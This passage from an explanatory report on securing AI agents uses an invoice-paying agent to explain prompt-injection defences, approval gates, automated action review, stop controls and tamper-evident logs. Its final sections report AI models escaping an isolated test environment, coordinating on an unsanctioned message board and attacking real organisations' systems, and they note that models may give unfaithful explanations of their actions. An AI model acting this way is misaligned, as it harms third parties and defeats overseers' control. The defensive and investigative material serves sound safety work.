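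*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The attackers got malware onto an engineer's computer through a coding test in a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. Constantin does not describe what the AI tool had permission to do.

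Late in November, InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), citing Yahoo Finance, reported on a $6.3 billion theft at Binance. Yi He, the company's co-chief executive, said the theft might be connected to overly broad access rights the company had granted when it introduced internal AI tools. The final technical cause was still unknown.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal lists an "over-broad deployment permission" among the conventional steps of the attack, none of which required an AI model. His remark is therefore not a finding about the AI tool's own access. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected to the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*.

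If Yi He's suspicion is right, the case shows that excessive access is dangerous even without prompt injection. The attackers were working from an employee's computer, and anyone who controls an agent user's computer may be able to use everything the agent can reach.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule gives developers a way to check a design for the worst combinations of access before they build it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

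- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state, such as by moving money or deleting a file, or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three properties in one session, that is, without restarting with a fresh context window, it should not run autonomously, and a person or another reliable check must supervise it. Meta took inspiration from a similarly named policy for the open-source browser project Chromium and from Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta".

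The rule prevents an attack by removing one of the conditions it needs. In Meta's example, a spam email contains instructions for an assistant to collect the private contents of its user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if the agent processes the email (A), can access the inbox's private contents (B), and can send them out (C).

The invoice agent has all three properties. Suppose an email arrives in the printing company's name, with an invoice for the expected 1,840 euros and a request to pay it into a new bank account. The firm could redesign the agent in several ways.

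It could remove A by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders. This would stop a stranger, but not a thief who had broken into the printing company's mailbox. It could remove B by running the agent without access to sensitive data or systems, for instance in a test environment, but then the agent could not pay real invoices.

Restricting C suits this agent best. It could still pay accounts that the firm already trusts, but a payment to any other account, including the new one, would wait for the clerk. The clerk could then phone the printing company at the number in the firm's records, not the one in the email.

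This solution can fail if the agent can edit supplier records. The email could get the agent to add the new account to the trusted list and then pay it, and both steps would look legitimate. The agent must therefore be unable to edit the list, or every change to it must also go through the clerk.

Meta allows an agent to switch configurations partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. A developer might also split the invoice agent into two sessions, one that reads the mail and writes notes and a fresh one that reads the notes and pays. The second session still has property A if the notes repeat the hostile sentence.

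Meta says its rule addresses the most damaging results of prompt injection but does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges in general. An agent that followed the rule could still pay the same invoice twice after a timeout. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a user may blindly confirm whatever the agent proposes.

### Patterns that keep hostile text away from decisions

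Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work at universities and at companies including IBM and Google, start from the stricter requirement that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six design patterns that move toward this goal, each of which limits the agent's ability to solve arbitrary tasks.

In the **action-selector** pattern, the model only translates a request into one of several actions that programmers have written in advance, and it never receives the results. When the clerk asks the agent to pay the weekend's invoices, the model selects "pay matched invoices". Ordinary software then compares each invoice with its order and pays the account in the supplier record. The model never reads the email about the new account, so the email's wording has no effect on the payment. The drawback is that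 the programmers have to do nearly all the work themselves, and their software may fail to process an invoice with an unusual layout.

The **plan-then-execute** pattern lets the model receive results, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. It plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add another step, although it can change the body of the email. If the invoice agent plans to read the mail, find the order and make a payment, the hostile email can't get it to search the payroll files. But if the plan takes the account number from the email, the thief still receives 1,840 euros, even though the agent follows its plan.

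The **map-reduce** pattern limits what untrusted text can contribute. The scaffold gives each document to a separate model without dangerous tools, and passes on only a restricted kind of answer, such as a number or a yes or no. Another program or model then combines the answers. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks for files with this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. Each isolated model reports only whether its file contains an invoice, so malicious text in a file can at most cause that file to be sent to accounting. For payments, the answer could have fields only for an order number and an amount in digits, so the new account number would not be passed on.

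Willison proposed the **dual LLM** pattern, of which map-reduce is a special case. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, stores the quarantined model's answers under labels such as $ACCOUNT. The privileged model can then request a payment to $ACCOUNT without seeing the account number, which the orchestrator fills in when it calls the payment tool.

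This prevents instructions in the email from reaching the model that has the tools, but the account number could still be wrong. If the quarantined model copied the number from the email, the orchestrator would send the money to the thief. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identify the same weakness in an email assistant whose quarantined model drafts replies. An attacker who can influence the draft may be able to hide sensitive data in it, or instructions aimed at the user's colleagues.

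**Context minimisation** deals with hostile text in the user's own request. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add wording meant to get a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's words, and has the model write its reply from the query results alone. An honest user can also introduce hostile text by accident. If the clerk pastes the suspicious email into the chat and asks which account the firm has on file, the scaffold can look up the supplier, delete the pasted text, and have the model answer from the supplier's record.

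The remaining pattern, **code-then-execute**, replaces the plan with a program, so each piece of data can be traced from its source to its use.

### CaMeL and the origin of data

In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a program from the user's request before any untrusted data comes in. The program can call tools and pass text to a model that has no tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite CaMeL as an implementation. CaMeL, the framework in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), tracks where data came from.

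For the printing company's invoice, such a program might read:

```
email    = read_mail(since="Friday")
details  = quarantined_model("find the order number and amount", email)
order    = find_order(details.order_number)
supplier = find_supplier(order.supplier)
pay(supplier.account, details.amount)
```

In the last line, the amount came from the email through the quarantined model, and the account came from the firm's supplier record. A payment rule can use these origins, for example by requiring that the account number come from the supplier record and that the amount equal the one on the purchase order.

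The email about the new account has no effect on this program, which never reads an account number from it. Tracking matters if the model writes a worse program, such as one whose last line takes the account number from the email. Without tracking, that program would pay the thief. Tracking lets software outside the model establish that the number came from an email and refuse the payment or refer it to the clerk.

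Tracking could also help the clerk decide. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that an explicit account of how data flows may help people verify an agent's actions more efficiently. A clerk who reads that the account number comes from an email received on Sunday has more reason to check it than one who is asked only to approve a payment of 1,840 euros to the printing company.

A trusted origin doesn't guarantee a correct value. If a caller tricked the clerk into changing the supplier record last month, the thief's number now comes from a trusted source. The email also still supplies the order number, so quoting another supplier's order could cause a payment to the wrong supplier, though not to the thief. Allowing only one payment per order would limit that damage. Somebody has to think of such rules for every tool that can do harm, and a missing rule may go unnoticed until an attacker finds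 it.

### What the limits cost

Strict limits can make an agent much less useful. People use agents instead of fixed scripts because an agent can read something unexpected and change course, and the patterns deliberately restrict that ability. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a file assistant built as an action-selector loses most of the benefit of having a language model do the searching. A database agent that never sees its query results cannot judge whether they answer the question. If the printing company really has changed banks, the restricted invoice agent leaves a genuine bill unpaid until the clerk deals with it.

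Meta concedes that its rule is a poor fit for some of the uses people want most, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping to consult a person is disruptive or ineffective. Coding agents are another hard case because the error messages, documentation and other people's code they read should affect what they do next.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that unrestricted agents are not a safe alternative. They consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They ask instead which useful agents people can build securely now. For an assistant that handles email and calendars, they find that the choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text, so a sufficiently flexible plan would do little to reduce the assistant's usefulness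 in most uses. These are arguments about proposed designs, not measurements of how many tasks real users would lose.

NVIDIA's reply is more optimistic and draws on the history of the web. Browsers began treating the code in web pages as untrusted and isolated each page in a sandbox, and online commerce relied on that protection as it grew. The comparison is incomplete because an agent is often valuable for carrying information from one system to another, while a web page can usually do its job without access to the user's other tabs.

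A limit interferes more with an agent's work when untrusted text often has a legitimate reason to change what the agent does. Invoices seldom have one. Suppose, as another illustration, that four of 500 genuine invoices in a year came with a new account number. Keeping account numbers in emails away from the payment tool would then require only four phone calls from the clerk, and the agent could handle the other 496 invoices.

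Such limits make a coding agent less useful, so the developer may have to divide the work. One agent could read the web in a sandbox that holds no private data or production credentials. A person, or a second agent that accepts only reviewed code, would then deploy its code. This is slower than using one agent for everything, and the reviewer can still miss malicious code, but a hostile web page would no longer have a direct route to the firm's live systems.

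## Approving, stopping and tracing an agent's actions

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. The invoice agent might pay a trusted supplier, within the payment limit, for goods that never arrived, and access limits would not prevent it. Other published principles therefore call for a person to approve some actions beforehand, and for people to be able to stop a run that is going wrong and trace which agent acted and for whom.

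### Approval gates and levels of autonomy

At an approval gate, the scaffold holds the model's call to the payment tool and shows it to the clerk. If the clerk refuses, the scaffold returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result, and the model can propose something else.

At an approval gate, the scaffold must run exactly the call that the clerk saw, so that the model can't change the account number after the approval. The approval prompt should also show the clerk the payee, the amount, the account number and the source of that number. Asking only whether to allow the payment tool is a much weaker check.

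Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might always allow Claude to read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

The more an agent can do between approval gates, the more autonomy it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. For example, a developer can let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run unattended, and make a far more capable agent ask before every step. The paper's scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

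| Level | User's role | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk pays the invoices and asks the agent to find an order or check a total |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the invoices, and the clerk can take over any of the agent's |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for the clerk's views, for example on a disputed bill |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or reaches a payment that needs approval |
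| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything, and the clerk can only watch the log or switch the agent off |

Engineers used scales of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulators and industry can build on.

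One product can span several levels. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent from level 2 to level 4, and warn that people using a single chat window may not anticipate which requests lead to real actions. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a database changes, can run in the background without it.

At level 4, somebody has to decide which actions need approval. A sensible rule would depend on whether anyone can reverse the action, how much it could cost, and whether it affects people outside the firm. The invoice agent could read files and pay matched invoices to known accounts without asking, but would need the clerk's approval to pay a new account. Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that already ask for approval only at high-risk steps, such as logging in and paying. Three command-line agents ask before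 sensitive operations, such as editing files or running commands, and five agents have a mode for watching critical actions live.

Whether an action is consequential can depend on where it happens. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one may reveal trade secrets. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action. If the model makes that judgment, it can skip the approval step when it is mistaken or hijacked, so the scaffold should apply fixed rules wherever it can.

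### What users do with approval prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They seem to think harder about a plan than about a single command, although some of the rejections must reflect a preference for another approach, not a worry about safety.

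Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. By June 2026, nearly half of the active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

Experience also changes how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Over a similar span, users go from interrupting 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action and watch the work, stepping in when necessary.

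That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. In Claude's classification of the reasons, people interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), then because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Someone who often corrects an agent's approach may still miss a dangerous command.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

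The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a clerk with access to the firm's bank account. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product while preparing to replace manual approval as the default. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if repeated prompts make people less attentive.

Fewer approval prompts can improve oversight. Suppose the invoice agent produces 600 prompts in a day and the clerk takes 5 seconds to review each one, which is barely enough time to read it. The reviews take 50 minutes in total. If fixed rules let 580 of the actions through, the clerk can take 2 minutes on each of the other 20 and finish in 40 minutes. That is enough time per prompt to open the supplier record and compare account numbers.

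The benefit depends on choosing the right 20. If the forged invoice is among the other 580, nobody looks at it. Approving a whole plan has a similar weakness, because the clerk may agree to "pay the printing company" before the agent opens the email with the request for a new account.

### Whether automated review can keep pace

Better approval prompts don't help much if an agent acts faster than anyone can read, or if forty sub-agents act at once. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before a person notices. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, the share of tool calls with some human involvement already falls from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

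The usual response is to have software review the actions. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can check and reverse later. A second model reviews most other actions, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

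Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the reviewing model because the agent might produce a persuasive argument for a bad action. It also withholds tool results, since hostile text usually enters through them. As a result, if the user never named a particular job, the reviewing model can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one the agent made up.

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about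 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the code's shared history. An invoice reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "sort out the printer's bill" as permission to use a new account.

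In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused. Its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. The reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Anthropic's other results are weaker evidence that the reviewer helps. None of 720 prompt injection attempts by the testing company Trajectory Labs succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those approved manually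 and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Automated review therefore looks better than an inattentive person and worse than a careful one. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Human reviewers get tired at different times, but a reviewing model that misreads a phrase may misread it in every firm that uses it.

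*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that automated review costs money to run, and that cutting its budget could make it less effective. For the invoice agent, it is probably best for software to check every action and the clerk to check the few that are expensive or hard to reverse.

### Stopping an agent

To pause an agent, the scaffold stops calling the model but keeps the run's text and memory so that the run can resume later. To terminate it, the scaffold ends the run, drops pending tool calls and revokes the agent's credentials. Neither step undoes the agent's earlier actions. Undoing them requires a rollback to an earlier state.

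A message asking the model to stop is the least reliable stop control. The model receives it only at its next step, and any tool already running will continue. A hijacked model may still request another payment, and even a well-behaved one may continue if the scaffold later leaves the message out of a summary. A reliable control acts on something the model's output cannot change, such as the program that runs the loop, the credential the bank accepts, or the network connection to the model.

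The agent must also be unable to weaken the control. Auto mode's default rules block attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions. They also block scheduled background jobs, because a job the agent set up before the user pressed stop would still run afterwards.

Stopping an agent also means stopping its sub-agents, but Chan and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that there is no general method for detecting when an agent has created one. If every sub-agent starts through the scaffold, the scaffold can keep a list and stop them all. But an agent with a company credit card might rent a server and start another agent there that isn't on the list. Cancelling credentials also helps because it cuts off any sub-agent that depends on them, wherever it runs.

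A stop can also come after the scaffold has sent a payment but before the bank replies, so it is unclear whether the money has left. The developer can give each payment a unique reference, have the scaffold check that reference with the bank after every stop, and have the bank refuse a second payment with the same reference. The scaffold could also give an operation a few seconds to finish before cutting it off.

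Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. Four agents can act autonomously but have no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some enterprise platforms, a firm can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so it might have to halt all its invoice processing to stop one faulty run.

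Users of five of the 30 agents, including Perplexity's Comet browser, cannot easily intervene or steer once a task has begun. These counts come from public information up to the end of 2025, not from tests, so some agents may have undocumented controls, and a documented stop button may not always work.

### What a rollback can restore

Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample of other companies' agents were irreversible. At that rate, requiring approval for every irreversible action would interrupt an agent about eight times in a thousand calls, which a person could manage. But Claude classified each call separately, with little information about the surrounding system. Nearly half the calls also came from software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version of their work. An agent that sends emails and pays bills probably takes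 irreversible actions more often.

| What the agent did | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| Changed a file | Restoring a saved version |
| Deleted a supplier record | Restoring a backup that the agent could not also delete |
| Paid the wrong account | Recalling the money, if the banks can still recover it |
| Sent a wrong email | Sending a correction, though the recipient may have acted already |
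| Revealed the payroll file | Nothing can make it secret again |

Restoring an agent's own computer to an earlier state doesn't reverse a bank transfer or recall an email the agent has sent. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot physically injuring someone, which can't be undone and so has to be prevented or compensated for. They also expect some businesses to resist rollbacks, because an online shop can't easily plan its stock if agents' orders may later be reversed.

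Easy rollbacks could make people less careful. If the bank always returned the money, the firm would have less reason to watch its agent, and the developer would have less reason to build good oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with a premium or a deductible, so that the people who can prevent mistakes still pay part of the cost.

### Which agent acted, and for whom

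Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own history, memory and tools. If a payment goes wrong, knowing that the invoice agent made it may not help much, because forty copies may have been running, each with its own instructions. Existing identifiers are poorly suited to telling instances apart and tracing their actions. Several users can share an internet address, and a login token applies to one service, so it can't link what an agent did at the bank to what it did in the mailbox.

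An identifier is most useful when it can be traced to someone accountable for the agent. In what Chan and colleagues call identity binding, a service verifies a person or company and then links that identity to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim, as with a car's number plate.

Few agents identify themselves reliably today. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifying details that websites can check, while six resemble an ordinary person using Chrome. Amazon has threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent.

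When agents delegate work, the record has to preserve the whole chain. For the printing company's invoice, it might show that sub-agent 71-4 made the payment, that agent 71 started the sub-agent while working for the accounts clerk, and that the clerk's request covered one payment of 1,840 euros. No agent in the chain should have more authority than the person or agent that delegated the work to it.

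In Anthropic's auto mode, a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so a reviewer given only the sub-agent's run would treat everything as authorised by the user. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the main agent hands it over, while the reviewer can still compare it with the user's words. It checks again when the sub-agent finishes, because the sub-agent may have read hostile text in the meantime.

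### Signed web requests

Anyone can copy an identifier that an agent states, so some developers use digital signatures. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Its software uses the private key to sign parts of each web request, and the receiving website uses the public key to check the signature. The common method is HTTP Message Signatures, a technical standard for web traffic that the RFC Editor announced in *RFC 9421 on HTTP Message Signatures* (2024). ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the index that signed its requests this way.

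Meunier and Major (2026) adapt the method to bots and agents in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Each signed request includes the web address where the agent's operator publishes its keys. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then recognise, limit or block that operator even if its internet address changes.

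Meunier and Major state that a valid signature shows only that somebody with one of the published keys signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

The draft's minimum signature covers the website's name and the address of the keys, but not the content of the request. This matters for payments because anyone who obtained a signed payment request could reuse the signature at the same bank, with a different amount and account, until it expired. The draft recommends an expiry time of at most 24 hours. Signing the content as well would prevent anyone from changing the amount or account, but the draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages and has no content to protect.

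Meunier and Major also leave delegation out of scope, and they advise against keys tied to individuals because these would make people easier to track. The bank could learn which company's agent service sent a request, but not which clerk or sub-agent was behind it. It would need separate evidence for that, which is one reason NIST, the US standards agency, is also working on agent identity.

### Action logs and how to detect tampering

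The invoice agent's action log should record each tool call with its inputs, result and time, the agent's identifier, the chain of delegation and the name of anyone who approved the call. A hash chain makes changes to the log detectable, including changes by the firm's own staff, who may be tempted to alter an entry after a loss.

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short value, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find a different record with the same value. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's value from the entry itself and the previous value. A toy version that readers can check by hand uses this rule, starting from 0:

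new value = the last three digits of (previous value × 31 + amount paid)

| Payment | Original amount | Original value | Amount after tampering | Value after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,840 | 840 | 1,480 | 480 |
| 2 | 650 | 690 | 650 | 530 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 590 | 1,200 | 630 |

Somebody has changed the first payment from 1,840 to 1,480 euros, which changes every later value. An auditor who wrote down 590 at the end of the day will notice that the log now ends in 630. This toy rule would be easy to cheat, because many different amounts lead to the same three digits. Real systems use much longer values and functions designed to make such matches hard to find.

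The auditor's copy is essential because a firm that controls the entire log can change an entry, recompute every later value and present a chain that looks intact. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that logs kept within an operator's own systems can provide evidence of tampering, but that outsiders still have to trust the operator. Regularly sending the latest value to an independent party, or publishing it on a blockchain, prevents the firm from changing earlier entries unnoticed.

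Even then, a hash chain protects only recorded entries. If the scaffold never logs a payment, the chain has no gap and every hash is still valid. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports a test from another recent preprint in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the scaffold's own log flagged none of them, but a log kept outside the scaffold flagged all 28.

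For the invoice agent, the bank's records are the natural choice of outside log. An auditor who finds six payments on the bank statement and five in the agent's log knows that an entry is missing. The bank doesn't record which files the agent opens, so the firm's file server should keep its own record of them. Such independent records do more to make an audit trustworthy than a more elaborate chain over the scaffold's log.

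### What readable reasoning adds

An action log can show that the agent paid a new account but not why. Many models write out their reasoning before they output a tool call, and some scaffolds save it. If the reasoning includes "the email gives a newer account number, so I will use that one", an investigator knows to examine the email, and a clerk who sees it in time can stop the payment. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents provide detailed action traces with visible reasoning. Six others show only summarised reasoning, without the details of the tool calls.

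An agent's explanation of an action may not reflect what actually produced it, because the explanation is more output from the same model, not a record of its internal computation. A model could write that the account number matched the supplier record when an email had determined its choice. The reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode doesn't receive such text. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and tool results, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that went too far.

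It makes sense to monitor both a model's reasoning and its actions. Anthropic notes that a model might state a harmful intention in its reasoning even when its actions look harmless, or conceal the intention and still take an action that a rule blocks.

Developers can also test an agent's stated reason for an action. If the agent writes that it chose an account because the number was in the supplier record, developers can run the same task in a sandbox with a different number in the record. If the agent still pays the old account, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it pays the new one, the explanation becomes more credible, although one test can't rule out other influences.

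### The privacy cost of complete logs

A complete log of the invoice agent's actions would contain the firm's emails, its suppliers' bank details and perhaps remarks about a customer's debts. A personal assistant's log could reveal far more. Chan and colleagues (2024) warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about the agents becomes almost equivalent to information about their users. Governments or companies could use it for surveillance, and anyone who stole the logs could learn which agents were worth attacking.

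One way to reduce this problem is to monitor actions without storing them. Software can check each payment against the rules as it happens and keep no record if the payment passes. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud providers already offer business customers monitoring for abuse without lasting logs. But this kind of monitoring finds only the problems the rules anticipate. If the firm discovers in December that a supplier has been overcharging since March, it will need records of the earlier payments, which the software did not keep.

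A firm can also match the detail of its logs to the risk. It might record every payment in full but only count the agent's routine file searches. It can also restrict who sees the logs. Chan and colleagues propose giving each party the least access that its legitimate purpose requires. That may be only statistics or records without names. Access to records that identify a user could depend on a compelling need or a third party's approval.

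Deleting personal data can conflict with a hash chain, because the chain fails verification if an entry is removed. The firm can avoid this by storing the emails separately and putting only their hashes in the chain. It might keep the amounts, account numbers and approvals for seven years and delete the emails after ninety days. If a supplier later produced its own copy of an email, the firm could check it against the stored hash, but it could not recover the text from the hash if nobody had kept a copy.

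## Testing agents and responding when they leave their task

Payment limits, approval gates and stop controls can each work on their own but fail together. Suppose the clerk stops the invoice agent just after it has sent a payment and restarts it an hour later. The scaffold reloads notes that list the invoice as unpaid and creates a new payment reference, and the agent pays again. The developer would probably find this problem only by running the whole agent, because each safeguard worked correctly. Such tests can also do harm, as several companies learned in 2026 when agents under test broke into the systems of real organisations.

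### What a test of the model alone misses

Testing a model alone means giving it a text and examining its answer. A tester might describe a suspicious invoice and find that the model always recommends phoning the supplier. This is weak evidence of what the model will do at the fortieth step of a run, when a tool has returned an error, the scaffold has summarised the early steps and the supplier record is two months out of date.

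Some failures happen only when more than one agent is involved. Suppose the printing company sends its invoice and then a reminder with a second copy, and the main agent gives each copy to a different sub-agent. Both sub-agents check the payment history at the same moment, find no payment and pay the 1,840 euros. Each run looks faultless by itself, so testing one agent at a time would not reveal the double payment.

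A much larger failure of this kind came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The incident involved many agents communicating with each other, which no test of a single agent could have revealed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's findings, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

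Casper and Mindermann's research priorities include two ways of finding such failures: adversarial testing of several agents working together, and benchmarks that narrow the gap between an agent's reliability in tests and in real use.

### Testing the whole agent and releasing it in stages

In a whole-agent test, the tester runs the model, scaffold, tools and permissions that customers will get in a copy of the real environment. An invoice agent, for example, gets a mailbox full of test invoices and a bank interface with dummy money. The tester then introduces problems, such as a bank timeout after a payment has been accepted, an outdated supplier record, an email containing hostile instructions, or a duplicate invoice. The tester judges the result by the dummy bank balance, because the agent's own report may leave out what went wrong. The tester needs to repeat the test whenever the model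 is replaced or the system prompt is rewritten.

Even a long series of clean results proves less than it seems to. Suppose the agent handles 300 test invoices without a wrong payment. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

The test rules out only error rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. A firm that pays 5,000 invoices a year could still make 50 wrong payments. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs, and even those would cover only the situations the tester thought of.

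A phased release limits the damage from situations nobody anticipated. The invoice agent might spend its first month proposing payments that the clerk makes by hand. It could then pay ten regular suppliers up to 500 euros each, and receive its full limits only after three months without a wrong payment. The developer should write down in advance what would send the agent back a stage, because a firm that has got used to the agent will otherwise be tempted to explain away the first bad payment.

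The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally and to use them mainly for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. TechInformed reports that the agencies also want operators to monitor tool calls, memory and decisions as well as inputs and outputs, and to use several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

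### Claude models on the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July 2026, stopped all its cyber security evaluations the same day, and found three incidents the next day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

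All four happened in exercises built by one outside partner, Irregular. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack. The models ran without the safeguards against cyber attacks that Anthropic's released products have, because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do.

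In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The package stayed there for less than an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task.

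In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had repeatedly written that the systems they reached were part of the simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this.

Anthropic changed its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Researchers had rerun the models from various points in the incidents with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued in most reruns.

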